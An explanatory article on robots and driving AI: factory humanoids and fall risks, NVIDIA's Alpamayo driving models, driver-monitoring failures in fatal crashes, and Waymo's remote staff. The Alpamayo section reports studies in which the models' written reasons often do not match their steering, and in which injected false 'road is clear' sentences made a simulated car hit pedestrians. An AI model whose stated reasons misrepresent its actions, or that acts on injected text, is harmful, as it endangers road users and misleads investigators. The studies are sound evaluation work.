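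A car maker could use a VLA to cope with jumbled parts without buying a robot that walks. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with simple grippers, and Gasgoo reports that in the Mercedes-Benz trial the model controlled Apollo 2's arms and hands. For kitting at a fixed workstation, a robot without legs looks like the better choice until somebody shows that moving the robot between jobs saves more than the legs cost.

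### Measured output and forecasts

None of these deployments has yet shown that humanoids raise a factory's productivity. To show that, a company would have to compare output per hour of human work, or per dollar, before and after the robots arrived, and include the hours people spend supervising and repairing them. The count of 90,000 parts at BMW measures output but not how much human work the robot saved, because technicians may have spent many hours keeping it running.

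A slow robot can still save labour. If a person picks twice as fast as the robot, an eight-hour robot shift replaces four hours of human picking. If the robot fails 19 times and a worker spends two minutes fixing each failure, the fixes take 38 minutes and reduce the saving to a little under three and a half hours. But if each failure also stops the line for one minute, production halts for 19 minutes. At 24 cars an hour, the rate that Figure's totals imply, the plant would lose about eight cars, which would cost far more than the labour saved.

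A robot could make up for low speed by also working at night. Figure 02's ten-hour weekday shifts did not test this. They covered less than a third of the hours in a week, so the robot could work more hours if it can run without technicians nearby.

Elon Musk has presented Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, as a potentially enormous business extending far beyond car making. Tesla stopped building two car models at part of its California factory to make room to build the robot. That decision is evidence of how much Tesla is willing to risk on Optimus, but it doesn't show what the robot can do. Carscoops points out that car factories are already heavily automated, which may limit how much humanoids can add.

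Car makers say that robots would take repetitive jobs that are hard to fill and create more skilled work in maintenance, while labour representatives expect fewer jobs. A robot that works at half a person's speed lowers output if it replaces someone but raises it if the job would otherwise stay empty, a difference that is important for an ageing country. BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's results do not show which case would be more common.

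### A machine that falls when it loses power

The usual way to make an industrial robot safe in an emergency is to cut the power to its motors. Brakes in the joints of a fixed arm then hold it in place, and a wheeled robot with a wide base stays upright. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If someone presses the emergency stop while it is standing, it can fall on someone nearby.

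Simple physics shows how serious this could be. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform pole of height $h$ that tips over from its feet. With $g$ as the acceleration due to gravity, its top reaches the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gh}$$

If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples over without bending, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot whose knees fold would land more softly and closer to its feet, but a machine about as heavy as an adult can still seriously injure someone it lands on. Any metal parts it is carrying fall too.

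Engineers can have the robot kneel or sit down before its power is cut. This takes time and depends on the balancing software, which may itself have failed. If kneeling takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.8 metres. The robot could fall on anyone within a further 1.7 metres, so a sensor would have to detect the person about 4.5 metres away. In a busy aisle, people would set off such a sensor all day, and the robot would spend much of its shift kneeling.

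SiliconANGLE reports that the centre-of-gravity control in Gemini Robotics 2 lowers the risk of falls. However, the control stops working if the robot loses power or its computer fails. Oil on the floor, a collision with a trolley or a broken joint can also make a robot fall when nobody is near the stop button. A fallen robot may block an aisle that forklifts use.

A fence solves most of these problems by keeping people out of the robot's reach, as it does for conventional robot arms. But a fenced humanoid cannot share aisles and trolleys with people, which is much of the reason for buying one. If a car maker has to build a fence anyway, it could install a faster, cheaper arm instead.

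The published results from Spartanburg and the Mercedes-Benz plants do not include counts of injuries, falls or near misses, so they cannot show how safe the robots were. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. His complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

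## Alpamayo: a driving model that writes its reasons before it steers

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models (VLAs) for driving, made by the chip company NVIDIA. Before the model plans the car's path, it writes a sentence giving a reason for what the car should do, such as stopping because a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. If the car hits someone, people will want to know why. The written reason can help explain the crash only if it is connected to how the car drove, and several research groups tested whether it is in 2026.

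Self-driving software traditionally consists of separate programs that detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path and control the car. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this division makes each program easier to understand but loses information between programs. Many developers therefore train a single network to go from camera images to a planned path, mostly by copying human drivers. Such a network copes well with situations that are common in its training recordings but less well with rare ones, such as a digger half blocking a lane. NVIDIA's idea is that a model handles rare cases better if it must first name what matters in the scene.

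### From camera video to a trajectory

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 takes in two seconds of video from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with data on the car's recent motion. An encoder turns each image into about 160 vectors (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model already trained on 3.7 million questions about physical scenes, processes the vectors and writes the reasoning trace, which is usually one sentence.

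A smaller network, a diffusion-type decoder like π0's, then plans the trajectory in five steps instead of ten. This decoder uses the sentence and everything the VLM has computed from the images, so it is unclear from the design alone whether the trajectory depends on the text, the images or both.

The decoder puts out 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair consists of an acceleration $a$ and a curvature $\kappa$, which is how sharply the path bends. Software converts them into speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ one step at a time:

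$$v_{i+1} = v_i + 0.1\,a_i$$

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + 0.1\,\kappa_i v_i + 0.005\,\kappa_i a_i$$

If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the first acceleration is −2 metres per second squared, after a tenth of a second its speed is 9.8 metres per second and it has moved 0.99 metres. The researchers chose this form because recorded positions contain sensor noise, which disturbed training when the model had to predict positions directly. It also produces smoother driving. About 97% of the trajectories stayed within comfortable acceleration limits, compared with 44% for a version that wrote trajectories as tokens.

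The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, of which writing the sentence takes 70. A version without text takes 29. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about one metre in those 70 milliseconds, which is a small drawback if the sentence improves the driving. NVIDIA measured these times on an RTX 6000 Pro, a powerful workstation graphics card, so they do not show how fast the model would run on the computer in an ordinary car.

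### Where the reasons come from

A model can learn to write reasons only from examples, and the researchers found the existing examples poor. Some contained only general advice to be cautious, without naming an action. Others mentioned sunny weather or a wide road, which did not explain the driver's action. Some included events that had not yet happened, because the person writing the reasons had watched the whole clip.

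NVIDIA's annotators labeled the company's own dataset in two stages. They first watched only the two seconds before the driver did something new, and listed the objects, signals and road features that might matter. They then watched the next six seconds and picked what the driver had decided from a fixed list of seven options for speed, such as yielding, and eight for steering, such as changing lanes. They wrote a sentence linking the decision only to items from the first stage, so that no explanation could rely on later events.

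The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure. On a sample of 2,000, automatic grading agreed with human grading 92% of the time, and the structured explanations scored more than twice as high as free-form ones on cause and effect.

But neither an annotator nor GPT-5 has access to the driver's reason for braking. They have the camera footage and a record of what the car did next, and they write the most plausible connection between the two. A model trained on such sentences learns to explain driving as a well-informed onlooker would. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider this the root of the problem with written reasons in driving models generally.

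NVIDIA tried to tighten the connection with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts at the same scene and training makes the better ones more likely. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the average reward for the group is $\bar{r}$, its advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the one in the dataset. A simple program checks whether the text and the trajectory describe the same manoeuvre, and gives 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The last part favours trajectories that stay close to the human driver's and avoid collisions and jerky motion. The researchers added the parts one after another to a small model with half a billion parameters.

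| Training | Average distance from the human driver's path | Grade for explanation | Text matches trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| With reward for explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| With rewards for explanation and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| With rewards for explanation, match and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

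When the researchers rewarded the model only for good explanations, the grade for its explanations rose by almost half, but the text matched the car's movements less often than before. Also rewarding the model when the two matched fixed this, though they still disagreed about one time in six.

### How well Alpamayo-R1 drives

NVIDIA's headline claim is that writing out reasons improved the model's planning by 12% in difficult scenes. The researchers had the model predict six trajectories for recorded footage, then measured the average distance between the closest one and the path the human driver took over six seconds. The distance was 0.868 metres with written reasons and 0.994 without. The gain was about 5% in ordinary scenes. A real car can follow only one trajectory, so counting only the best of six overstates the accuracy of both versions.

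Tests on recorded footage don't reveal what happens after a mistake, because the recorded car stays on its original path. In a simulator, the model's steering changes what its cameras see next, and small errors can build up. NVIDIA simulated 75 difficult 20-second scenarios. The version that writes reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version that doesn't, a 35% reduction. It came dangerously close to another road user in 3% instead of 4%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction.

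The improvement in staying on the road is fairly convincing, but the one-point improvement in close encounters is not. One percentage point of 75 scenarios is less than one scenario, and the stated uncertainty is two to three points. When the researchers counted only encounters that were the car's own fault, the distance driven between incidents was nearly identical, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. The other cars and pedestrians also followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did, so they could not brake or move aside for it.

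NVIDIA also tested the model in a car, which drove through city streets without human intervention. *Alpamayo-R1* does not report how far the car drove, and a short distance would prove little because even a poor system can complete a few trips.

### Versions 1.5 and 2 Super, and the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Alpamayo 1.5, a 2026 model with about 10 billion parameters, has the same design but a stronger VLM and more training data. NVIDIA's public R1 model learned only from examples, while 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning to make its text and actions agree. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of what reinforcement learning does.

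Alpamayo 2 Super is much larger, with 32 billion parameters for understanding the scene and 2 billion for planning the trajectory, and can use up to seven cameras. In its developer guide, NVIDIA reports an average error of 0.911 metres for the best of six trajectories in difficult scenes, hardly better than the 0.916 of the smaller 1.5 Nano. In simulation it scored 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for Nano. It scored 0.433 for the quality of its explanations, below the 0.502 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model not built for driving.

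According to NVIDIA's guide, developers bring Alpamayo to production cars by training a compact model to imitate the large one, a process called distillation. The compact model runs on the car's own computer. One optional mode of 2 Super needs two graphics processors with at least 70 gigabytes of memory each, which shows why developers would not want to install the original in a car. Some press reports have nevertheless said that Alpamayo itself runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver assistance uses NVIDIA's software.

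The model driving a CLA is therefore not necessarily the research model. The car's system is Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road whatever the model writes. A distilled model may not write any reasons, because a carmaker can train it on the teacher model's trajectories without the written reasons. Researchers have tested the public research models, but those test results do not carry over to a CLA.

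### Replacing the model's text

NVIDIA presents the reasoning trace as insight into why the model made a decision, and uses it in safety validation. Agreement between the text and the driving is not enough to justify this, because both depend on the same images and could agree even if the text had no effect on the driving. Similarly, a passenger who sees a red light and predicts that the car will stop will nearly always be right, despite having no control over the brakes. To find out whether the text affects the driving, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same.

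Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), a team at Uber, did so in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the sentence a model had written with one of their own and let the model plan from there. As a control, they took out the model's own text and put it back. This changed essentially nothing, so the procedure itself did not disturb the driving. They ran all the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator.

The researchers first tried the method on ORION, a model that describes the scene, lists important objects and states what to do before it plans. ORION's text matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. When the text called for acceleration at low speed, the car accelerated, or at least did not contradict the text, 96.5% of the time. The researchers then took a passage that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. In 82% of steps, the model planned to travel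 less far, by an average of 0.437 metres over three seconds.

ORION's text influences its driving, but the influence has nothing to do with what the words mean. Shuffling the words shortened the planned distance by 0.429 metres, practically the same amount as the original text did. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by almost twice as much as the original. When the inserted text was a warning that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and the car should stop, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres a second instead of 6.5.

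Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. When the researchers inserted an instruction to stop for a stationary car blocking the lane, the model slowed down even though the road was empty. After two seconds it was 2.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, after four seconds 10.2 metres and after 5.9 seconds 20.1 metres, about a third of the route. With an invented pedestrian, it fell 14.9 metres behind. R1's reactions went in the same directions but were three to five times weaker, which suggests that the reinforcement learning in 1.5 connected the text to the driving.

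On another empty route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts because it kept writing about speed bumps and animals that were not there. With a sentence telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. False text can evidently stop a car even without tampering.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted a sentence into the model's written reasoning saying that the road was clear. The model had always stopped when it used its own text. With the false sentence, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but never hit a stopped car in four trials.

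Four trials per condition are too few to compare the two pedestrian positions. The evidence for a difference between pedestrians and the car is stronger. The model collided in seven of eight pedestrian trials and none of the four car trials, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the obstacle made no difference. According to the researchers, a car filling the lane dominates the image and overrides the text, while a pedestrian takes up too few pixels to do so. This pattern is worrying because pedestrians have less protection in a collision than people in cars.

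Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures are probably upper limits. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to it, so the cameras influence its driving less and the text influences it more. But fog, glare and darkness also reduce what the cameras contribute. If the text gains influence in those conditions too, a false sentence would affect the driving most when the model is most likely to write one.

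### Editing the text on real footage

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran a similar test on recordings of real roads and reached a less favorable conclusion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* covers ORION, both Alpamayo models and a fourth model, AutoVLA. The researchers deleted the text, rewrote or negated the decision in it, or replaced it with one from another scene, and measured how far the planned trajectory moved in each case.

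Any change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly, even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect. With $D$ as the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta = D(\text{edited},\ \text{original}) - D(\text{paraphrased},\ \text{original})$$

For comparison, they blanked out the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives the average shifts in metres. ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings.

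| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |

Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning moved its trajectory 14% to 19% as much as blinding the model did. Deleting the text had almost no effect, so the model can plan nearly the same path without a stated reason but will partly follow a wrong one. AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by whether text was present than by its meaning.

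The KAIST group then edited the camera images instead of the text. They used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a truck, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA, but not for ORION. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the camera images. The planned path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right to avoid a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but planned roughly the same path as before.

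The most damaging result came from unedited text. The researchers collected scenes in which a model's text described a planned move to the left or right, and checked which side the planned trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of recordings and 66 of 74 in the other. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes and R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

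This test may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo. The model's training examples include small shifts within a lane, and you can tell little about these from the end point, because by then the car may be back in the centre, or on the other side if the road bends. A stricter test would measure the car's position relative to its lane as it passes the obstacle. Even so, someone who has only the text and the end point would learn almost nothing from the word "left".

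### Why one study found a strong effect and the other a weak one

The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than R1, and that ORION hardly responds to it at all. They disagree mainly about how substantial 1.5's response is, and much of that disagreement comes from how they measured it.

Uber's 20.1 metres built up because the researchers inserted the false sentence at every step for almost six seconds. In a single step, the invented car shortened the planned distance by only 0.39 metres at the two-second mark. KAIST measured single plans, and rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 2.1 metres. If the extra braking in Uber's test were constant, 0.39 metres after two seconds would grow to

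$$0.39 \times \left(\frac{6.4}{2}\right)^2 \approx 4.0 \text{ metres}$$

after 6.4 seconds. The two results then differ by a factor of about two, although the abstracts read as if one team had found a steering wheel and the other an ornament. The calculation is rough, because KAIST's edits also changed steering and its figure excludes the effect of paraphrasing.

The simulator could account for the remaining difference. KAIST used real footage of the kind Alpamayo had learned from, which should make the model rely more on its cameras. Uber's route was also empty, so there was no traffic that might contradict the inserted text. Finally, Uber inserted instructions about speed, while KAIST's coin-toss result concerns steering, and a model could follow its text for one but not the other.

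An effect of 19% is large enough to be dangerous, but far smaller than one would expect if the text explained the model's driving. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and a shift of 2.1 metres is wider than most cars, so a fifth of the effect of blanking them is enough to cause an accident.

Other experiments also point towards a loose connection between the text and the trajectory. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons for a single scene, and the model's trajectory did not change. This shows that the text is sometimes irrelevant, but one scene cannot show how often. A larger test in the same paper has 7,285 questions about causes in real traffic, such as whether a car at a green light would still have driven on had the light been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while the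 general-purpose VLM paired with it scored 70.6%. Some of this gap may be due to formatting, because answers that did not fit the required format counted as wrong. Training for driving does not always lead to such a large drop, since another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below its VLM.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. The researchers had a person compare Alpamayo's explanations before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The trajectories often improved even where the explanation stayed the same or got worse. One of the researchers works at NVIDIA, which developed Alpamayo.

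In NVIDIA's results, learning to write reasons may have made Alpamayo-R1 better at staying on the road, perhaps because it taught the model to focus on the right objects. That does not show that any particular sentence it writes is the reason for a particular turn of the wheel.

### What a crash investigator or a driver can conclude

Suppose a car with such a model hits a pedestrian, and the log contains the sentence "the road ahead is clear". An investigator could conclude that the model failed to report the pedestrian. The investigator would not yet be able to conclude that the sentence caused the crash, or that the cameras missed the person, because the decoder also uses the images directly. In Uber's simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 failed to mention a pedestrian in its lane about a quarter of the time at distances over ten metres, yet it still stopped for pedestrians in the baseline trials.

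If the logged reason is instead that the car is stopping for a pedestrian, but the car did not stop, the fault probably arose after the model wrote the text. The planner may not have acted on the sentence, or the brakes may have failed to carry out the plan. The sentence is then useful evidence that the system had information about the pedestrian, but it should not count in the manufacturer's favour merely because it sounds responsible.

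An investigator could learn more by rerunning the seconds before the crash than by interpreting the log. An expert could change the text, as Uber did, or erase the pedestrian, as KAIST did. If the car brakes once the sentence is corrected, the sentence was very likely part of the cause. The car must have stored the camera recordings, the exact version of the model and the random numbers that the decoder started from, because a log of sentences alone is not enough for a rerun.

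A more basic problem for a driver supervising the car is that the text may change faster than they can read it. Reading a twelve-word sentence takes about three seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 40 metres and the model may have replaced the sentence dozens of times. A driver who sees a correct description of the crossing may also relax, although the planner's output does not have to match it. An obviously false sentence, such as one about an animal on an empty road, is a good reason to take over, but the driver still needs to keep watching when the text is sensible.

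Making the text describe the driving more truthfully would not necessarily make the car safer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which giving the text more control over the trajectory makes it a better explanation of the driving but also makes it easier for a false sentence to cause a crash. ORION's explanations are useless, but a false one would not affect its driving. A designer who wants the text to influence the driving therefore needs a separate collision safeguard that does not rely on the text, much as a robot needs a stop that works without its planner.

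Foutter and colleagues propose rewarding a model for consistency at every stage, from what it sees to its stated reason to its trajectory. Their method improved consistency by 4% over a standard approach that already rewards agreement between text and action, and the model responded 1.6 times as well to rare, artificially altered scenes. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still plan its path using a different process.

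Gao and colleagues create training examples with older planners that follow written rules, recording which rule applied, which manoeuvres the planner rejected and which it chose. The explanation and the trajectory then come from the same calculation, so nobody has to infer the driver's motives. In simulation with three cameras, a model trained on detailed explanations of this kind had an average error of 0.26 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.47 metres for one trained on trajectories alone. The researchers describe the reasoning as tied to the motion by construction. That is true of the examples, but the trained model could still learn to produce both from the images without using the explanation to choose the trajectory. Testing this would require replacing the model's written reasoning and checking whether the trajectory changes.

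### Driving without written reasons

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) surveys intermediate steps that a driving model can use in place of sentences before it acts. Some are visual. FSDrive, for instance, generates images of how the scene will look next and plans from those. Others are latent, meaning they are numbers inside the network that nobody can read as text. One advantage of a predicted image over a sentence is that an engineer can later compare it with what happened, down to the position of each car.

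Older learned systems offer something similar. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD, a single network that detects and tracks road users, maps the road and predicts which areas will be occupied, and is trained to plan well. These results can show whether the network had detected the pedestrian, though they do not explain a decision in words. As with text, someone would still have to alter them to learn whether they influenced the plan.

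Written reasons for driving decisions are far from standard in production cars. The British company Wayve trains networks to drive directly from sensor data, and Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software in its ProPILOT driver assistance from fiscal 2027. This would put a learned driving system into an ordinary Japanese car, with the human driver still responsible.

Chinese carmakers have moved faster with VLAs. Li Auto began delivering one to customers in 2025, and that November XPeng announced a second-generation VLA that turns images into actions without first describing the scene in language. Skipping the language step saves time, which would be 70 of 99 milliseconds in Alpamayo-R1, and removes the risk that a mistake in the written reasoning will send the car into a pedestrian.

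Outsiders can learn little about how these cars reach their decisions. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when the makers had published too few technical details for a comparison. Uber and KAIST could test Alpamayo because NVIDIA had released the model for anyone to download. Car buyers have no such access to the model in their car, and investigators have it only if the manufacturer provides it.

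## Who intervenes when a driving model fails: drivers and Waymo's remote staff

When a driving model makes a mistake in a Level 2 car, the driver has to correct it before the car hits anything. In a Waymo taxi, which is Level 4, the car's own software has to do this, and remote staff only give advice. Drivers tend to stop paying attention, and remote staff can give a wrong answer or be too busy to give one.

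### How far a car travels before the driver takes over

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres each second. If an obstacle appears just as the driver looks away, the distance the car needs to stop is

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{away}} + t_{\text{react}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_{\text{away}}$ is the time until the driver looks up, $t_{\text{react}}$ is the time the driver then takes to start braking, and $a$ is the deceleration. The table uses an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which corresponds to firm braking on a dry road.

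| Driver looks up | Distance needed to stop from 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| Already watching | 97 m |
| After 3 seconds | 180 m |
| After 5 seconds | 236 m |
| After 8 seconds | 319 m |

These delays match those of real warning systems. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, expects a warning once the driver has looked away for three seconds. Ford's BlueCruise waits five seconds, and if its first warning is only visual, it gives a stronger one after eight. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic for someone who has to work out what is happening before choosing whether to brake or steer.

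### Why attention fades as the system improves

A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes has a reason to keep watching. If the car needs correcting once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives an hour a day will go almost three years without seeing a failure, and watching the road will seem pointless. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation. Drivers using Level 2 systems look away from the road for longer and do other things more often than when they drive manually. Some let their minds wander, and others deliberately text or watch videos.

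If drivers miss more mistakes as they come to trust a system, this can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every ten hours and the driver misses 1% of them, so that one goes uncorrected every 1,000 hours. If a better system makes a mistake every 100 hours but its more trusting driver misses 10%, one still goes uncorrected every 1,000 hours.

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The older method checks for slight turns of the steering wheel by the driver's hands, which reveal little about where the driver is looking. Newer cars have a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software sorts each glance into a zone, such as the windscreen or the centre screen, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road.

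### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, is far simpler than a model like Alpamayo, but the driver's job is the same. In February 2024, a Ford using it in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, Texas, at 120 km/h and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car travelled 167 metres in that time, and he was watching the road for about 33 of those metres.

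Each short glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so the system classed the driver as attentive. Euro NCAP's rules also require a warning when glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB calculated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that followed those rules would probably have warned him again. Another warning might not have helped, since he had already received two in that time.

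Eight days later in Philadelphia, a driver impaired by alcohol hit two stationary cars at about 116 km/h in a work zone with a 72 km/h limit, killing the drivers of both. The monitoring system recorded her as looking ahead, but she was probably using her phone. When investigators had someone hold a phone on top of the steering wheel in the same model of car, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

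Neither car braked. Ford had programmed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling faster than about 105 km/h, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. The owner's manual did not mention this. In both cases, the driver of the car in front had just swerved around the obstacle, so an attentive driver had some chance of avoiding it.

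### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does much more of the driving but is still a Level 2 system. It relies entirely on cameras, so a separate program has to detect when they can't see properly, for example because of glare, and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It found that the program either missed the problem or gave a warning only immediately before the crash. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who is warned one second before impact has 28 metres left, less than a third of the distance needed to stop.

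Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into FSD breaking traffic laws. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), it began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light.

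*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies further deaths from federal records, some of them redacted. A system can be on during a crash without having caused it. The number of reports is also a poor basis for comparing carmakers. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 incidents reported to NHTSA since 2021, but its cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned about one of its two fatal crashes from a post on a message board.

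### Waymo's fast and slow models

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two parts of the company's driving software that process the scene at different speeds. The fast part, the sensor fusion encoder, combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The encoder produces a list of objects and their properties, along with vectors for the rest of the network. The slow part is a vision-language model (VLM) that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted with its own driving data.

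The fast encoder and the vision-language model (VLM) each cover a weakness of the other. In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car. The encoder handles such cases. The VLM is for rare situations in which the car's response depends on the meaning of what is in the scene. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder finds room to pass, while the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

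Both parts feed a third network, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. As with Alpamayo, the full models are too large to run in a car, so the cars use distilled versions.

Before the car follows a trajectory, a separate onboard program checks it. Waymo calls this check rigorous, but its description leaves out which rules the program applies and how often it rejects a trajectory. The list of objects makes the check easier because software can test directly whether a path comes too close to a cyclist. An end-to-end network, which goes straight from camera images to steering, provides no such list. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's "safety bar at the scale that we operate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion,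 since Tesla and Wayve are betting on end-to-end systems, but it also has more driverless experience than most companies.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Companies that run driverless vehicles mostly limit their remote staff to giving advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, can advise a truck about an unusual road closure but cannot steer or brake it. Tesla is an exception, as its remote staff can drive a robotaxi at up to 16 km/h, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

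Waymo described its system in a letter to the same senator in February 2026. Nobody watches the cars continuously. When the software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a staff member trained for that type of request. The staff member sees live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The task may be checking whether the car is clean, answering a question about the road or drawing a path around an obstacle.

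The car's software stays in control throughout and can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Staff take seconds to answer, and in most cases the software has resolved the question by itself before the answer arrives. Remote staff therefore can't help a car avoid a collision. Waymo has one tool that comes closer to teleoperation. It lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at about 3 km/h. By February, they had used it only in training.

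Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines. The fleet provides 400,000 rides a week, an average of 34 an hour for each person on duty. Staff could therefore spend at most about one and three-quarter minutes on each ride, so they can't be secretly driving the taxis. They could still be helping on every trip. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help, but could not obtain a figure from any of them.

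Signals between a car and the remote staff take a median of 150 milliseconds one way for the American offices and 250 milliseconds for the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would be a serious handicap for someone steering remotely, but it matters little for someone answering a question about a blocked road. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

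### When many cars ask at once

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the requests piled up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service and directed them to pull over.

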